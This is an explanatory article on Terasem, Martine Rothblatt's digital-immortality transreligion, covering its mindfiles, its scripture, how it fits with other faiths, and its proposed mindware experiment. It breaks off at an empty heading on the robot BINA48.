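# Terasem: Martine Rothblatt's movement for digital immortality, its mindfiles and the robot BINA48

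## What Terasem is and what it teaches

Terasem is a small American movement whose members hope to outlive their bodies as software. Martine Rothblatt and her wife, Bina Rothblatt, founded it in the early 2000s. Its members, called joiners, record their memories, opinions and habits in digital files and expect future programs to turn those files into living minds. For them, this aim is as much religious as technical. Terasem calls itself a transreligion, by which it means a religion that spans all others and that people can join without leaving their own.

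Martine Rothblatt is a lawyer and entrepreneur who specialised in space law, founded the satellite radio company Sirius, and then started United Therapeutics, which develops drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs. She was still its chief executive in October 2026, when *United Therapeutics (NASDAQ:UTHR) Stock* (Williams, 2026) reported a sale of her shares. Gabriel Rothblatt, the founders' son and a former pastor of the movement, put her share of Terasem's costs at 99.5 percent in an interview for New Times' *Terasem*.

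The founders took their inspiration from two novels by the American science fiction writer Octavia Butler, *Parable of the Sower* and *Parable of the Talents*. The heroine, Lauren Olamina, a Baptist minister's daughter, grows up in a near-future America that is falling apart and founds a religion named Earthseed. Its central doctrine is that God is change. People cannot stop change, but they can shape it, and Olamina wants them to shape it so that humanity settles the stars. Terasem explains its name as a translation of Earthseed, from *Terra* (Earth) and *Sem* (seed).

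The Rothblatts kept Earthseed's God, whom people can shape, and its ambition to leave the planet. They added the prospect of individual immortality. Earthseed has no afterlife, and near the end of her life Olamina admits that she can offer her followers only a chance of immortality for the species. In *Octavia Butlers fictional religion of ‘Earthseed’ inspires real religious movement*, Giulio Prisco (2014), himself a Terasem joiner, doubted that so impersonal a creed could move many people. He thought Terasem's openness to technological resurrection was a good first step towards something warmer.

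### The organisations and who belongs to them

Terasem began as three legal bodies. The founders incorporated Terasem Movement, Inc., the educational charity, in Melbourne Beach, Florida, in 2002. It ran workshops and publications and kept the files of CyBeRev, an early recording project. The Terasem Movement Foundation, formed in Vermont in 2004, runs the recording website LifeNaut and the talking robot BINA48. Terasem Movement Transreligion, also formed in 2004, is the religion itself. It has a house of worship in Florida and another in Vermont, and calls each by the Hindu word *ashram*.

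Terasem now lists the first of these bodies, the charity, as "dissolved". According to Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*, it merged with the Foundation on April 1, 2021, and the merged body kept the Foundation's name. The two remaining bodies are formally separate nonprofits but have close ties. A local newspaper report, Addison Independent's *Nonprofit seeks immortality through technology*, says that the Transreligion paid $525,000 for a house in Bristol, Vermont, in December 2009, and that both bodies planned to move in. Martine Rothblatt was president of the Foundation's board at the time, and the couple had given it $515,000 in 2008. So the same people and money support both the religion and the research into its main promise.

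Terasem's activity today is mostly talk and writing, most of it online. It relaunched its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (cyberconsciousness is Rothblatt's word for consciousness in software) with Prisco and Gabriel Rothblatt as editors, and folded an older journal on nanotechnology into it (Terasem, 2024). The newest issue, *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Volume 14, Issue 1* (Terasem, 2026), came out in July 2026. Three people wrote or edited all six pieces, and four of the six titles are about spaceflight. Terasem also holds a colloquium on Zoom twice a year. The one in December 2025 was about where AI is heading, and for July 20, 2026 Terasem announced seven speakers on "a better Spaceflight Revolution". Joiners meet online every month, and a preacher who signs as Swami G published addresses to the Terasem community in *Swami G's Homilies* from December 2024 to June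 2025.

Nobody outside Terasem seems to have a reliable figure for how many people have joined. Membership is hard to count partly because it is loosely defined. In *Terasem Movement Transreligion*, a talk to Mormon transhumanists, Gabriel Rothblatt (2013) said that anyone who works for Terasem's goals already is Terasem and doesn't need to join formally. Women of Grace's *Rapture of the Nerds*, a hostile Catholic retelling of press reports from 2014, attributes a figure of 32,000 to the movement's founders. But that figure counts people who had used the recording service, and someone can open an account to store family stories without adopting a religion. Prisco, who joined formally in 2011 and helps to run the colloquia, calls the movement "small but growing" in Turing Church's *Terasem*, a page of his newsletter. The journal's short list of contributors supports the "small" part of that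 description.

### Mindfiles and what they are for

Terasem's doctrine leans on a handful of technical terms, most of them Rothblatt's.

- A mindfile is a digital record of a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values.
- Mindware is future software that would turn a mindfile into a working, conscious mind. Nobody has written it.
- A mindclone is the software mind that would result from running mindware on a particular person's mindfile.
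- Biostasis is the preservation of a person in the hope of later revival, either as a frozen body or as stored information.
- Whole brain emulation is the copying of a mind by scanning a brain and simulating its structure on a computer.

To make a mindfile, a participant writes down a thought, memory or feeling, or talks about it on video, and uploads the result to a website. Jessica Roy described this procedure in *TIME* in 2014, and MercatorNet's *Silicon Valley immortality* quotes her description.

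This approach differs considerably from whole brain emulation. Someone who scans a brain copies its machinery and hopes the copy will behave like the person, without needing to know what any memory is about. A Terasem joiner instead collects the behaviour, meaning words, stories and answers to personality questions, and leaves mindware to construct machinery that would produce it. A joiner can start now, while no one can yet scan a human brain in the necessary detail. But the record holds only what the person expressed, and largely only what they chose to include, so mindware would have to guess the rest. Ruben Novoa, a joiner from Argentina, acknowledges this limit in *Reflections on the Truths of Terasem 3.4.4* (2020), writing that until some machine can download a mind directly, the available information will be whatever each person decides to include.

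### The four Truths

The movement's scripture is *The Truths of Terasem*. Martine Rothblatt wrote the original, and joiners expect to revise it; there are editions from 2012, 2016 and 2024. Gabriel Rothblatt told New Times that the book has six questions, such as "Where is Terasem?", each with ten points that have further points under them, and that it uses acronyms throughout to help readers memorize it. Four short statements sum it up: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological, and love is essential.

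Martine Rothblatt openly acknowledges that these claims differ in kind. In a passage that Novoa quotes, she writes that most of the book summarises well-confirmed science, that other statements follow logically from it, and that the rest are "self-fulfilling prophecies", which will come true if people act to make them so. That is a fair description of a programme, which people can adopt without evidence that it will succeed. It fits only part of the creed, though. Effort might produce better software, but it cannot settle whether a person whose record survives has died, because that depends on what death is. None of the four headline statements is a confirmed scientific finding.

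The first Truth, "Life is purposeful", means that life's purpose is to create diversity, unity and joyful immortality. In his 2013 talk, Gabriel Rothblatt argued that nature automatically selects for all three, and that since we are here, however we got here, we have a duty to live as long and as joyfully as possible. The biology is shaky, because natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, and nearly all of those organisms age and die. Even if it did favour long life, a duty would not follow from that. The first Truth works better as a statement of what joiners value, and Martine Rothblatt's remark about prophecies suggests that she would not much mind that reading.

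The second Truth is the most important. In Gabriel Rothblatt's wording, "nobody dies so long as enough information about them is preserved". Terasem teaches that such people are in "cybernetic biostasis" and that future mindware will revive them, if they want it, to healthy and independent life. He did not say how much information is enough, whether an hour of video, say, or ten thousand answers to a questionnaire. The Addison Independent left out the word "enough" when it summarised the belief, which implies that any surviving information would do, even a name on a gravestone. In her book *Virtually Human*, Martine Rothblatt takes up the harder question of whether even a perfect record could amount to the person.

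There is also a moral condition. Point 3.4.4 of the 2016 edition excludes vicious people from what the book calls cyber-resurrection, on the ground that it is wrong to cause pain in an emulated world. Novoa accepts the rule but shows that it would be hard to apply. Someone has to decide who is vicious, which comes close to deciding who lives and who dies. He would leave the decision to the future technological God, who will be far more intelligent than any human. But God would have only the mindfile to judge by, and bad people can lie in their mindfiles about what they value. If the liar is long dead, the emulation may be harmless or even good, though not quite the person who lived. A liar who is still alive might be able to tamper with his false double and make it dangerous to others. Novoa admits that he has no solution and asks other joiners for one.

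"God is technological" means that God is unfinished and people are making God through technology, not that joiners worship computers. Terasem teaches that people do this by building technology that is increasingly all-knowing, ever-present, all-powerful and benevolent, until very small machines, used within ethical limits, connect every consciousness and control the cosmos. Martine Rothblatt told *TIME*, in remarks repeated by Women of Grace, that God is "in-the-making by our collective efforts" and will be complete when everyone can joyfully experience technological immortality. The Transreligion's website used to answer the question of whether God exists with "partially so". Butler's Olamina also wanted her followers to shape God, but her God was change itself, already at work in every stone and insect. The Rothblatts turned that force into a being that people must construct, so it might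 never be completed or might turn out badly. Their definition of God includes benevolence, which gives joiners a goal and rules out a powerful but cruel machine, but it doesn't assure them that they will reach that goal.

The fourth Truth defines love as the happiness of others being essential to your own, which resembles ordinary moral teaching. But love is also central to Terasem's goal, because Terasem teaches that God is complete only when love connects everyone. No joiner can therefore reach that goal alone, and a technology that made only a few people immortal would fall short of it.

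### One ocean, and the return of the dead

The four statements rest on a picture of what a person is. The *Truths* open with the line "Consciousness waves people the way the ocean waves water", which Turing Church quotes. In this image, each person is a passing wave, and the ocean is a collective consciousness that is the underlying reality. This supports the teaching on love well enough, because if we are all part of one consciousness, your happiness is partly mine. It fits less comfortably with mindfiles. People who really thought of themselves as temporary forms of a shared consciousness would have little reason to work so hard to preserve one individual. Joiners seem to want both to merge and to survive, which is why the first Truth includes both "diversity" and "unity".

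Some of them also hope to bring back people who left no records. The *Truths* promise that the souls of ancestors return when we emulate their lives and surroundings, and base this on the work of two physicists, citing "Dyson's Eternal Life Postulate (1979) and Tipler's Universal Cyber-resurrection Theorem (1989)". According to Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, the universe will eventually collapse, after intelligent life has spread through all of it, and the collapse will supply unlimited computing power. Our descendants could then simulate every human being who ever lived, recorded or not. Tipler spoke at the movement's first workshop on nanotechnology in 2005, where Rothblatt praised him for grounding immortality in "solid math and physics" instead of religion. Terasem also lists him among the colloquium speakers for 2022 and 2025.

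The physics is much less solid than that. Freeman Dyson calculated that in a universe that expands forever, living things might think without end on a finite store of energy by slowing down and sleeping for longer and longer. He did not propose to raise the dead. Tipler's theory requires a universe that collapses, so the two results cannot both apply to ours. Astronomers have since found that the expansion is speeding up, which counts against a collapse and is also a problem for Dyson's scheme.

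Prisco has pushed the book further in this direction with two sections he proposed for the 2024 edition, both of which Terasem accepted. He printed them in Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium next Sunday, July 20. You are invited!* (2025). In them, Terasem is the name of a future cosmic mind that reaches across space and time, retrieves mindfiles "from the fabric of multiversal reality" and brings back everyone who ever lived. He credits the idea of bringing everyone back to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who held that resurrecting our ancestors is humanity's common task.

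This requires a new meaning for "mindfile". Prisco defines it as the information contained in a person's mind, whether or not anyone ever recorded it. The recordings that joiners make become partial mindfiles, which are useful as a guide for the later search but no longer necessary for revival. How much information counts as "enough" in the second Truth therefore matters less, since a person with a bad record, or none, could still be revived. But this relies on a technology that the new text itself describes as indistinguishable from magic. "Everyone who ever lived" must also include the vicious, so if the 2024 edition still has point 3.4.4, the book now contradicts itself. Prisco says openly that he wanted to put his own group's tenets into Terasem's language, and he plays down life extension in favour of the cosmic side. Other joiners may read the book differently.

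### What joiners do

Gabriel Rothblatt sorted Terasem's main rituals into uploading, networking and meditation. Uploading covers the mindfile, but he also counted keeping a diary, telling stories and reciting scripture, since each passes information on to a new mind. Networking is similar to congregating and spreading the word in other religions. Meditation includes prayer and yoga, especially kundalini yoga. He said there is strong scientific support for kundalini yoga's effects on hormones and circulation, but he named no study.

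Joiners hold a gathering on the tenth of each month, at ten in the morning or ten at night. One person alone is enough, according to the movement's website, "because I am You, You am I, and We are One". At the Florida ashram, New Times reported, people began with music, read half a chapter of the *Truths* aloud, discussed it and finished with yoga. The monthly gathering has continued on Zoom, still on the tenth at ten in the morning, and joiners still read the book together. Terasem also has four holidays a year and sets aside one day a week for reading, exercise, sensuality and meditation.

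Terasem also practices spacecasting, the broadcasting of mindfiles into space. When *TIME* reported from Melbourne Beach in 2014, the mindfile operation occupied the basement of a cottage with two satellite dishes behind it. Terasem's people said the dishes were for sending out the files in case they one day reached an alien species that wanted them, though that species would have to write the mindware itself.

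## Can a believer in another faith accept Terasem?

According to Two Kingdoms' *TechnoReligion*, a short notice on a university website, a Christian, Jew or Muslim can join Terasem without giving up their religion. But that covers only what Terasem permits. Judaism, Christianity and Islam have their own rules about what else a member may believe, and all three forbid the worship of any other god.

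### What "transreligion" means

In his 2013 talk, Gabriel Rothblatt said that a transreligion transcends religion and encompasses all religions, adding, "Essentially, secularism." Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt (2022), in *Dini Transhümanizmin Bir Örneği Olarak Terasem Trans-Dini*, a Turkish article in a journal of Islamic studies, explain that "trans" here means going beyond and including, rather than changing from one thing to another. Terasem compares itself to a forest and the older religions to its trees, and an oak doesn't have to become a pine to belong. A transreligion therefore has its own beliefs and rites but counts every other religion as part of itself, so it asks nobody to convert.

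Terasem adds four beliefs of its own and leaves the teachings of Judaism and Christianity alone, whereas someone who merged the two religions would have to reconcile their teachings. It does borrow some vocabulary, and its holidays include a Seder of freedom on March 10 and a Seder of nature on June 10. But the Jewish Seder retells how God freed the Israelites from Egypt, and Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt see no real connection beyond the shared word.

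Despite Gabriel Rothblatt's remark, Terasem isn't quite a secular philosophy either, because it has a scripture, a God under construction and a promise that the dead will return. It also doesn't behave like a rival church, which would want people to leave their old one. Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, however, argue that Terasem set out to replace the existing religions, which it saw as obstacles to nanotechnology. They cite Terasem's claim, on a web page, that ignorance led to the suppression of nanotechnology, which now needs a transreligion to nurture it. But the passage names no religion, so it is weak evidence of a plan to replace them all.

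Gabriel Rothblatt's talk is better evidence of some hostility. He praised the variety of faiths as a strength, but he blamed "religious organizations" for war, deceit and corruption, and accused them of trying to monopolise God. His distrust of churches is awkward for a Catholic, whose faith includes the church's authority to teach.

### The argument for compatibility

Gabriel Rothblatt spoke to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, a group that tries to combine Latter-day Saint belief with the hope of overcoming human limits through technology. His argument that Terasem is compatible with other faiths can be set out in five premises.

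- Religions already promise immortality, as a reward for living the way God asks.
- Apart from capital punishment, no religion requires anyone to die in a particular way or after a set time.
- Religious people already do what joiners do when they keep journals, recite scripture and pray.
- All religion tries to realise godliness through cooperation, and people who build a technological God are doing the same.
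- Working for Terasem's goals is enough to belong, so nobody has to renounce anything.

Martine Rothblatt introduced Frank Tipler, the Omega Point theorist, at the movement's workshop in 2005. In remarks quoted by Turing Church, she said that many of the stories religions have handed down "are not inconsistent with" physical reality.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that a believer may want a very long life and may keep a diary, not that Terasem offers the same immortality as the believer's own religion or that Terasem's God is the believer's God.

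### Eternal life and the hour of death

Religions that promise eternal life usually mean more than life without an end. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a study of transhumanism by the Catholic Church's International Theological Commission, describes eternal life as a share in the life of Christ, which begins on earth and is completed in "the resurrection of the flesh". The study, published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, calls the transhumanist search for immortality within this world naive and arrogant.

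In Judaism and Islam, too, God raises the dead. Jews praise God in the daily prayers as the one who revives the dead, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides counted resurrection among the thirteen principles of Jewish belief. In the Quran, a doubter asks who could give life to decayed bones and is told that the one who made them the first time will do it. In both faiths God can do this without an archive, whereas Terasem's revival depends on whether enough information survived and whether somebody builds the mindware.

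A believer who joins Terasem could reply that God might work through engineers, as many believers think God heals through doctors. I find no obvious rule against that hope in any of the three religions.

The three religions, though, teach that the resurrection also brings God's judgment and a renewed world, which no engineer could supply.

Gabriel Rothblatt's point about a set time of death is wrong as stated. The Quran teaches that God does not delay a soul once its term has come, and the New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews says that people are appointed to die once. Neither text forbids medicine, since a patient who recovers had not reached the appointed time. He is therefore right that a believer may try to live longer. "Death is optional" goes further, because it lets the person decide whether to die. The International Theological Commission reserves that decision for God: "Only He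 can decide who is born and who dies."

Martine Rothblatt's remark about physics doesn't help much here. If Tipler were right, the dead could return without breaking any natural law, but that wouldn't show whether God had brought them back.

### A God that people make

The premise about God is the weakest of the five. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI, describes science and technology as part of humanity's "collaboration" with God in perfecting creation. But in that account God exists before the work starts, while in Terasem the work produces God.

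The two dicasteries call it idolatry to put a human artifact in God's place. They quote the Book of Wisdom's teaching that no one can form a god like himself, because the maker is alive and what he makes never is. They are criticizing people who turn to AI for meaning. People who join Terasem would protest that they don't worship computers, but this only partly answers the objection, because the dicasteries think that people who deify their own creation are really worshipping humanity.

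The Commission raised a related worry in 2026 about technology that acts as a spiritual guide and "mediator of the sacred". Terasem provided a small example in December 2024, when its preacher, Swami G, published a sonnet to the movement that ChatGPT had composed.

The difficulty for Muslims is the Quran's teaching that God is one, that he neither begets nor is begotten, and that nothing is like him. If Terasem's God is a second being, a Muslim who honours it gives God a partner, which is the gravest sin in Islam. If it is the same being, God is unfinished and needs human help. Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt similarly conclude that Terasem puts a created God in the Creator's place, and they see no way to reconcile that with religions whose belief in a creator is not open to debate.

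Jews face the same problem under Maimonides' principles, which hold that God created everything and is the first of all beings. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), a professor of modern Judaism writing as a scholar of religion rather than ruling on doctrine, argues that transhumanism gives technology religious significance. A Jew could value the technology without giving it that significance.

The one way a believer could avoid this conflict is to take "God is technological" as a figure of speech for a kind and well-connected civilisation, and go on praying to the Creator. Gabriel Rothblatt came close to this reading when he said that people create God in themselves and in their connections to each other. But the third Truth would then no longer be about God in the believer's sense, and Terasem would have given up the claim that conflicted with the believer's faith.

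### Souls, bodies and selves

Mindfiles raise a separate problem, because a religion may hold that a person is more than information, as Catholic teaching explicitly does. The dicasteries write that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, so the soul isn't a separate part that somebody could remove from the body. The Commission describes the soul as what organises matter into a living body. It compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, a family of ancient beliefs that sought to free people from the material world.

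Terasem has a partial answer, since its research foundation supposes that a revived mind could be placed in a new biological or nanotechnological body. Joiners therefore need not want to live without a body. But Catholic teaching rejects the idea of the body as a container that engineers could supply for a finished mind. Better software wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because the dicasteries hold that even a machine that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions.

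Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt object that Terasem ignores the soul and reduces a person to a set of data. They see mindfiles as the latest in a long series of mementos of the dead, who once left only a name, later a picture, then a voice recording and a video. A machine with all of someone's memories, and even feelings, would be a far better memento, but they doubt that it would make the person immortal once the soul had left.

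Buddhists would object for a different reason. Buddhism counts the craving to go on existing among the causes of suffering, and a mindfile exists to satisfy that craving. A mindclone would not be missing a soul, because Buddhism teaches that a person has no lasting self, only a stream of changing physical and mental events, and that rebirth continues the stream without carrying a soul across. A Buddhist could at least ask whether a mindclone continued the stream. Terasem's image of people as waves on an ocean of consciousness is also hard to reconcile with Buddhism, since many Buddhists would deny that there is a permanent consciousness underneath.

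Buddhist ethics offers more common ground. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) quote the Buddhist transhumanist Michael LaTorra, who argued that transhumanists already fulfil the bodhisattva vow, a promise in Mahayana Buddhism to save all beings. LaTorra took "save" to mean bringing them abundant good, which fits well with Terasem's teaching on love. Traditionally, however, the vow is to lead beings to awakening, and a long, happy life as software could leave them as attached to themselves as before.

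### Could software take a human's place?

People who join Terasem expect software minds, called mindclones, to carry on their lives, and Martine Rothblatt would count these minds as human. Horváth and Lovász cite a prediction that mindclones "will have the same religious inclinations as human beings". If so, a Catholic's mindclone would presumably want to go to Mass.

Catholic teaching gives software no obvious standing. The Commission describes human beings as having a "unique position in the cosmos", as creatures whom God called into a direct relationship, and the dicasteries hold that only a human person can be morally responsible. Jews share the belief that God made humans in the divine image. In the Quran, God appoints humanity as a steward on earth and commands the angels to bow to Adam. A devout Jew or Muslim might someday extend moral concern to software, but that alone would not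 give it the role that God gave to Adam's descendants.

Buddhists regard human birth as a rare opportunity for awakening, but they believe that animals and gods also have minds and can be reborn as humans. Whether software could count among these beings would depend on whether it was sentient, not on its origin in a computer.

One Catholic criticism of transhumanism does not apply well to Terasem. The Commission fears a split between an immortal elite and a primitive humanity left to die out, but by Terasem's teaching on love, that outcome would be a failure.

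### Why Latter-day Saints have the easiest fit

Gabriel Rothblatt chose a favourable audience, because Latter-day Saints are already familiar with the idea that people might grow into divinity. Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement, taught in an 1844 sermon that God was once a man and that people can learn to become gods. Latter-day Saint scripture describes spirit as a finer kind of matter, and the church teaches that God organised the world from material that already existed. Latter-day Saints see God and humans as the same kind of being at different stages, whereas Catholics and Muslims believe an unbridgeable gap separates the Creator from creatures.

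Some Latter-day Saint practices also resemble Terasem's. Gabriel Rothblatt was delighted to learn that Wilford Woodruff, a former president of the church, kept a journal for sixty-three years and wanted all members to do the same. Rothblatt called this the essence of uploading. Latter-day Saints also research their ancestors and undergo baptism on their behalf, which is similar to some joiners' hope of rescuing the dead through records.

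Even so, Latter-day Saints differ from Terasem in praying to a Heavenly Father who is already God and does not wait for humans to complete him. They hope to become like him through Christ's atonement and the church's ordinances, and they expect to rise with bodies of flesh and bone. Woodruff's journal could inform his descendants, but Latter-day Saints don't think God needs it to resurrect him. Catholics also speak of "divinisation", as a gift from God. Both churches share Terasem's wish to become godlike, but they rely on God to fulfil it, while Terasem relies on people and their technology.

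Gabriel Rothblatt was a member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, although he described people like him as generally free from religious affiliation. The invitation shows that some Latter-day Saints found his ideas worth hearing, but the association does not speak for the church, so this was not official approval.

### Terasem's replies

Xu, who joined Terasem and led monthly gatherings, says in the talk *Daily Transhumanist Spirituality* that everything in Terasem is optional and its beliefs are "essentially suggestions". On that view, a Muslim could practise the yoga without believing in the technological God. To become formal members, however, applicants must take a pledge to Terasem's collective consciousness, start a mindfile and record a video in which they accept the movement's basic principles, according to Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt. They don't have to renounce their own religion,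 but the principles they accept may contradict it.

Terasem also claims to surpass older ideas of God rather than exclude them. According to Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, it places today's humans midway between primates and future posthumans, and regards itself as too transcendent for people today to understand or judge. This claim protects the doctrine from criticism, but if it is true, nobody alive can judge whether Terasem agrees with Christianity.

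Giulio Prisco's cosmic version of Terasem is more promising for a believer. He puts humanity's expansion into space ahead of mindfiles and cryonics, and he has some support from Martine Rothblatt, who said in 2009 that "we must get religiously fanatic about galactic colonization". Turing Church quotes a summary by Prisco's late friend Dan Massey, in which humans build a God with the power "to reach back through time and across space" and bring about its own emergence.

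Prisco's reading removes some of the difficulties. A God who exists only in the future could perhaps hear today's prayers by reaching back through time. This God would also raise the dead, much as Jews, Christians and Muslims expect. Yet Massey calls it "finite", and it still owes its existence to human action. For a strict monotheist, a God that hears prayers and raises the dead but did not create the world is a more serious rival to the Creator than a clever computer is. Even a believer who could accept Prisco's reading might have to reject Terasem as other joiners understand it.

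### Sharing practices without sharing doctrine

The practices are much easier to combine. A Christian can record memories for her grandchildren, meet friends on Zoom and stretch before breakfast without believing anything new. Terasem schedules its connections six times a day, four hours apart, and a Muslim could fit one of them around the five daily prayers. Gabriel Rothblatt argued that only certain mantras give meditation a direct theological purpose, which implies that a cautious believer could leave those out.

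Some believers would not accept Terasem alongside their own faith. The Catholic organisation Women of Grace treats the yoga, the ashram and a statue of Buddha as signs that Terasem is a New Age religion, whatever Terasem says about other faiths. Horváth and Lovász suggest a more generous test, following the philosopher William James, who judged religious experiences by their effects on a person's life rather than their origins. By that standard, someone could benefit from both church and a Terasem gathering, though this would not make two contradictory beliefs about God both true.

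Perhaps few people who join Terasem have had to reconcile it with another faith, since MercatorNet describes most of its enthusiasts as atheists or agnostics. Before Xu found Terasem, he attended Christian, Muslim and Hare Krishna services and prayed to their gods, but privately interpreted everything as being about mind uploading and salvation through simulation. He said this worked for a while, but he wanted something that reflected what he really believed, and he left California to spend seven months with Terasem in Florida.

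## The mindfile experiment and BINA48

Terasem also presents revival as a testable scientific claim. Its research foundation works from the two Terasem Hypotheses. The first is that a sufficiently detailed mindfile, combined with future mindware, can yield a conscious analog of a person. The second is that engineers could download that analog into a biological or nanotechnological body, where it would have experiences comparable to those of someone born in the usual way.

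Martine Rothblatt's 2012 paper *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* describes a test of the first hypothesis, which Rothblatt expected to take decades. For the second hypothesis, the Foundation has so far only stored cells. Seven Days, a Vermont weekly, reported that from 2010 LifeNaut users could pay $99 for a kit, swab the inside of a cheek and have the Foundation keep the sample in liquid nitrogen. The DNA might one day help someone grow a body with the person's genes, but it holds none of the person's memories, which would have to come from the mindfile.

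### Collecting the mindfiles

Terasem gathered mindfiles through two websites. LifeNaut accepts writing, video, photos, music and voice samples. CyBeRev, short for "cybernetic beingness revival", relied more on questionnaires by William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who worked at the US National Science Foundation. He wrote more than 100,000 items for the project, which would take about 280 hours to answer at ten seconds each.

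Participants give two ratings for most of Bainbridge's items. For a prediction about the year 2100, for example, they rate how likely it is and how good or bad it would be. The ratings record both a belief and a value, so they can distinguish two people who expect the same future but feel differently about it.

CyBeRev's answers were cruder than its scale allowed. According to Matthew Stevenson and Bainbridge in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024), each statement came with a grid of 64 squares, with eight levels for each of two questions and no neutral option, and participants mostly clicked near the four corners. Stevenson and Bainbridge blame fatigue, and since September 2024 LifeNaut has asked the two questions separately, on nine-point scales with a zero in the middle. It offers four of Bainbridge's 500-item questionnaires alongside standard personality tests. Stevenson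 and Bainbridge had not yet checked whether the new layout produces better answers.

Rothblatt's paper gives about 500 participants for each site in August 2011. Other counts are much higher, probably because they include people who signed up and did little else. An early article in Seven Days reported that LifeNaut had 7,000 registered users, but only about 200 had made an avatar from their mindfile. The later Seven Days article reported more than 45,000 contributors, and no newer total seems to be public.

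None of these figures measures how many people have left a detailed record. Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and the Transreligion's vice president, estimates in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) that a strong mindfile takes twenty minutes a day for about five years, or roughly 600 hours. He prefers short clips of everyday behaviour to holiday videos. He also wants friends and relatives to contribute, which would help offset people's selectiveness about what they reveal of themselves.

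LifeNaut also gave users a preview of mindware in the form of a chatbot whose face was an animated version of the user's photo. Users talked to the avatar, and the software stored what it "learned" for later conversations. Bruce Duncan, the Foundation's managing director, admitted to Seven Days that the site's own demonstration avatar was still laughably un-human.

### Why a record might be enough

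Rothblatt thinks that mindware can work without copying a brain. In a 2007 talk printed in Terasem's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008), she pointed out that feathers seemed necessary for flight until the Wright brothers flew without them. Neurons might likewise be unnecessary for consciousness. She defined consciousness as a person's typical pattern of thinking and feeling, including perceptions and memories. If that is right, software with the same pattern would have the same consciousness, whatever hardware it ran on.

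The analogy supports the idea that nature's way of doing something need not be the only way. But the Wrights' success was easy to recognise because anyone on the beach at Kitty Hawk could see that the aeroplane was in the air. The builders of mindware would have no such way to see that a program was feeling something.

In the building process Rothblatt described, a candidate program reads the mindfile, extracts settings for that person's way of thinking, and combines them with the stored memories. Researchers then check whether the result shows autonomy. They revise the program and try again until it does, then look after its needs and prepare it for testing.

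The 2012 paper adds a counting argument to show that a limited set of traits can describe a great many personalities. The number of ways to choose *r* traits from a list of *n*, ignoring their order, is

C(n, r) = n! / (r! × (n − r)!)

Choosing five of 24 traits for each person gives (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 5,100,480 / 120 = 42,504 profiles. Mindware could therefore start from a common set of traits and wouldn't need a new design for every customer.

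If the world's eight billion people were divided among 42,504 profiles, each profile would fit about 190,000 people on average. Even choosing twelve of the 24 traits, which gives the most combinations, yields only 2,704,156 profiles. Rating each trait on a scale distinguishes people much better than recording only whether they have it. With a nine-point scale for each of the 24 traits, there would be 9²⁴ combinations, or about 80 billion trillion, though many would be rare or absent because traits tend to go together.

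Even a unique profile, however, could leave out almost everything about a person, as a passport number does. To rebuild someone, mindware would need to predict from the profile how that person would react in situations the mindfile never mentions, and counting combinations doesn't show that this is possible. The author Marshall Brain raised a related objection in an interview with Seven Days. People could write down everything they remember, he said, but "there are so many things we don't remember", and nobody can judge how much those things shaped them.

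### The psychologists' verdict

In the version Rothblatt presented in 2007, two psychologists would separately interview the living person for 25 hours over a year. Two more would later do the same with the software. The teams would compare notes, and the software would count as having the same consciousness as the person if they agreed that it did with a probability above 80 percent.

Rothblatt took the 25 hours from a protocol for counselling before gender surgery, and acknowledged that there was nothing magic about the number. The 80 percent has a weaker basis. She derived it from a self-consciousness questionnaire that had reliabilities of .79 and .84 when people retook it two weeks later. She read these figures as the probability that someone would get the same score twice, but they are correlations, which measure how closely people kept their relative positions between sittings. They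 give no reason to treat 80 percent as the point where two minds become the same.

The 2012 design drops the interviews with the living person. Instead, a panel of psychologists would study the mindfile, interview the software for a year, and judge whether the two showed a comparable consciousness. A favourable verdict would reject the null hypothesis that mindware and a mindfile do not produce a conscious analog of the person. The change is practical, since many participants may die long before anyone writes mindware, but it makes the test much weaker.

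Engineers would fit the software to the mindfile, and the psychologists would then judge it against that same mindfile. If a man never mentioned his temper, software that showed no temper could still pass. His sister would notice the difference, but the panel wouldn't include her. A better test would hide part of the mindfile from the engineers and check whether the software could predict it. If the participant were alive, psychologists could also ask both the participant and the software new questions.

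The assessors would also know that they were judging software, which could bias them for or against it. Rothblatt would leave psychologists who reject machine consciousness off the panel, because someone who thinks it impossible would vote no regardless of the evidence. But the remaining members would already accept the most disputed premise, so their agreement would do little to persuade anyone else. Resemblance could be judged more fairly if psychologists read transcripts of interviews with the person, the software and an actor who had studied the mindfile, without knowing which was which.

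Rothblatt herself lists several deficiencies in the experiment. It has no time limit, so its supporters could always explain a failure by saying that the right mindware hadn't arrived yet. She defends the hypothesis as testable in the sense of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, but no failure could disprove a claim that mindware will work eventually. She also wants a more exact definition of success.

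Her other worries are ethical. The experiment had no ethics committee, although it might create a being that could suffer. The person who made the mindfile can consent in advance, but the software can't consent to its own creation. In the 2007 talk, Rothblatt proposed giving a revived mind access to information, company and public channels of communication, and promising to move it into a body when that became possible. These provisions are humane, but they would apply only after the researchers had decided on the software's behalf to create it.

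Without mindware, the panel has had nothing to interview so far. The contents list of Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, which runs to July 2026, includes no title about a panel's verdict. Novoa hopes to make progress by combining a large language model with ACT-R, a program that imitates human reasoning with explicit rules. In a simpler approach, Stevenson and Bainbridge gave ChatGPT a selection of a respondent's questionnaire answers and asked it questions about them. They think chatbots are becoming a reasonable way to emulate the person behind a mindfile.

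### BINA48, a mindfile with a face

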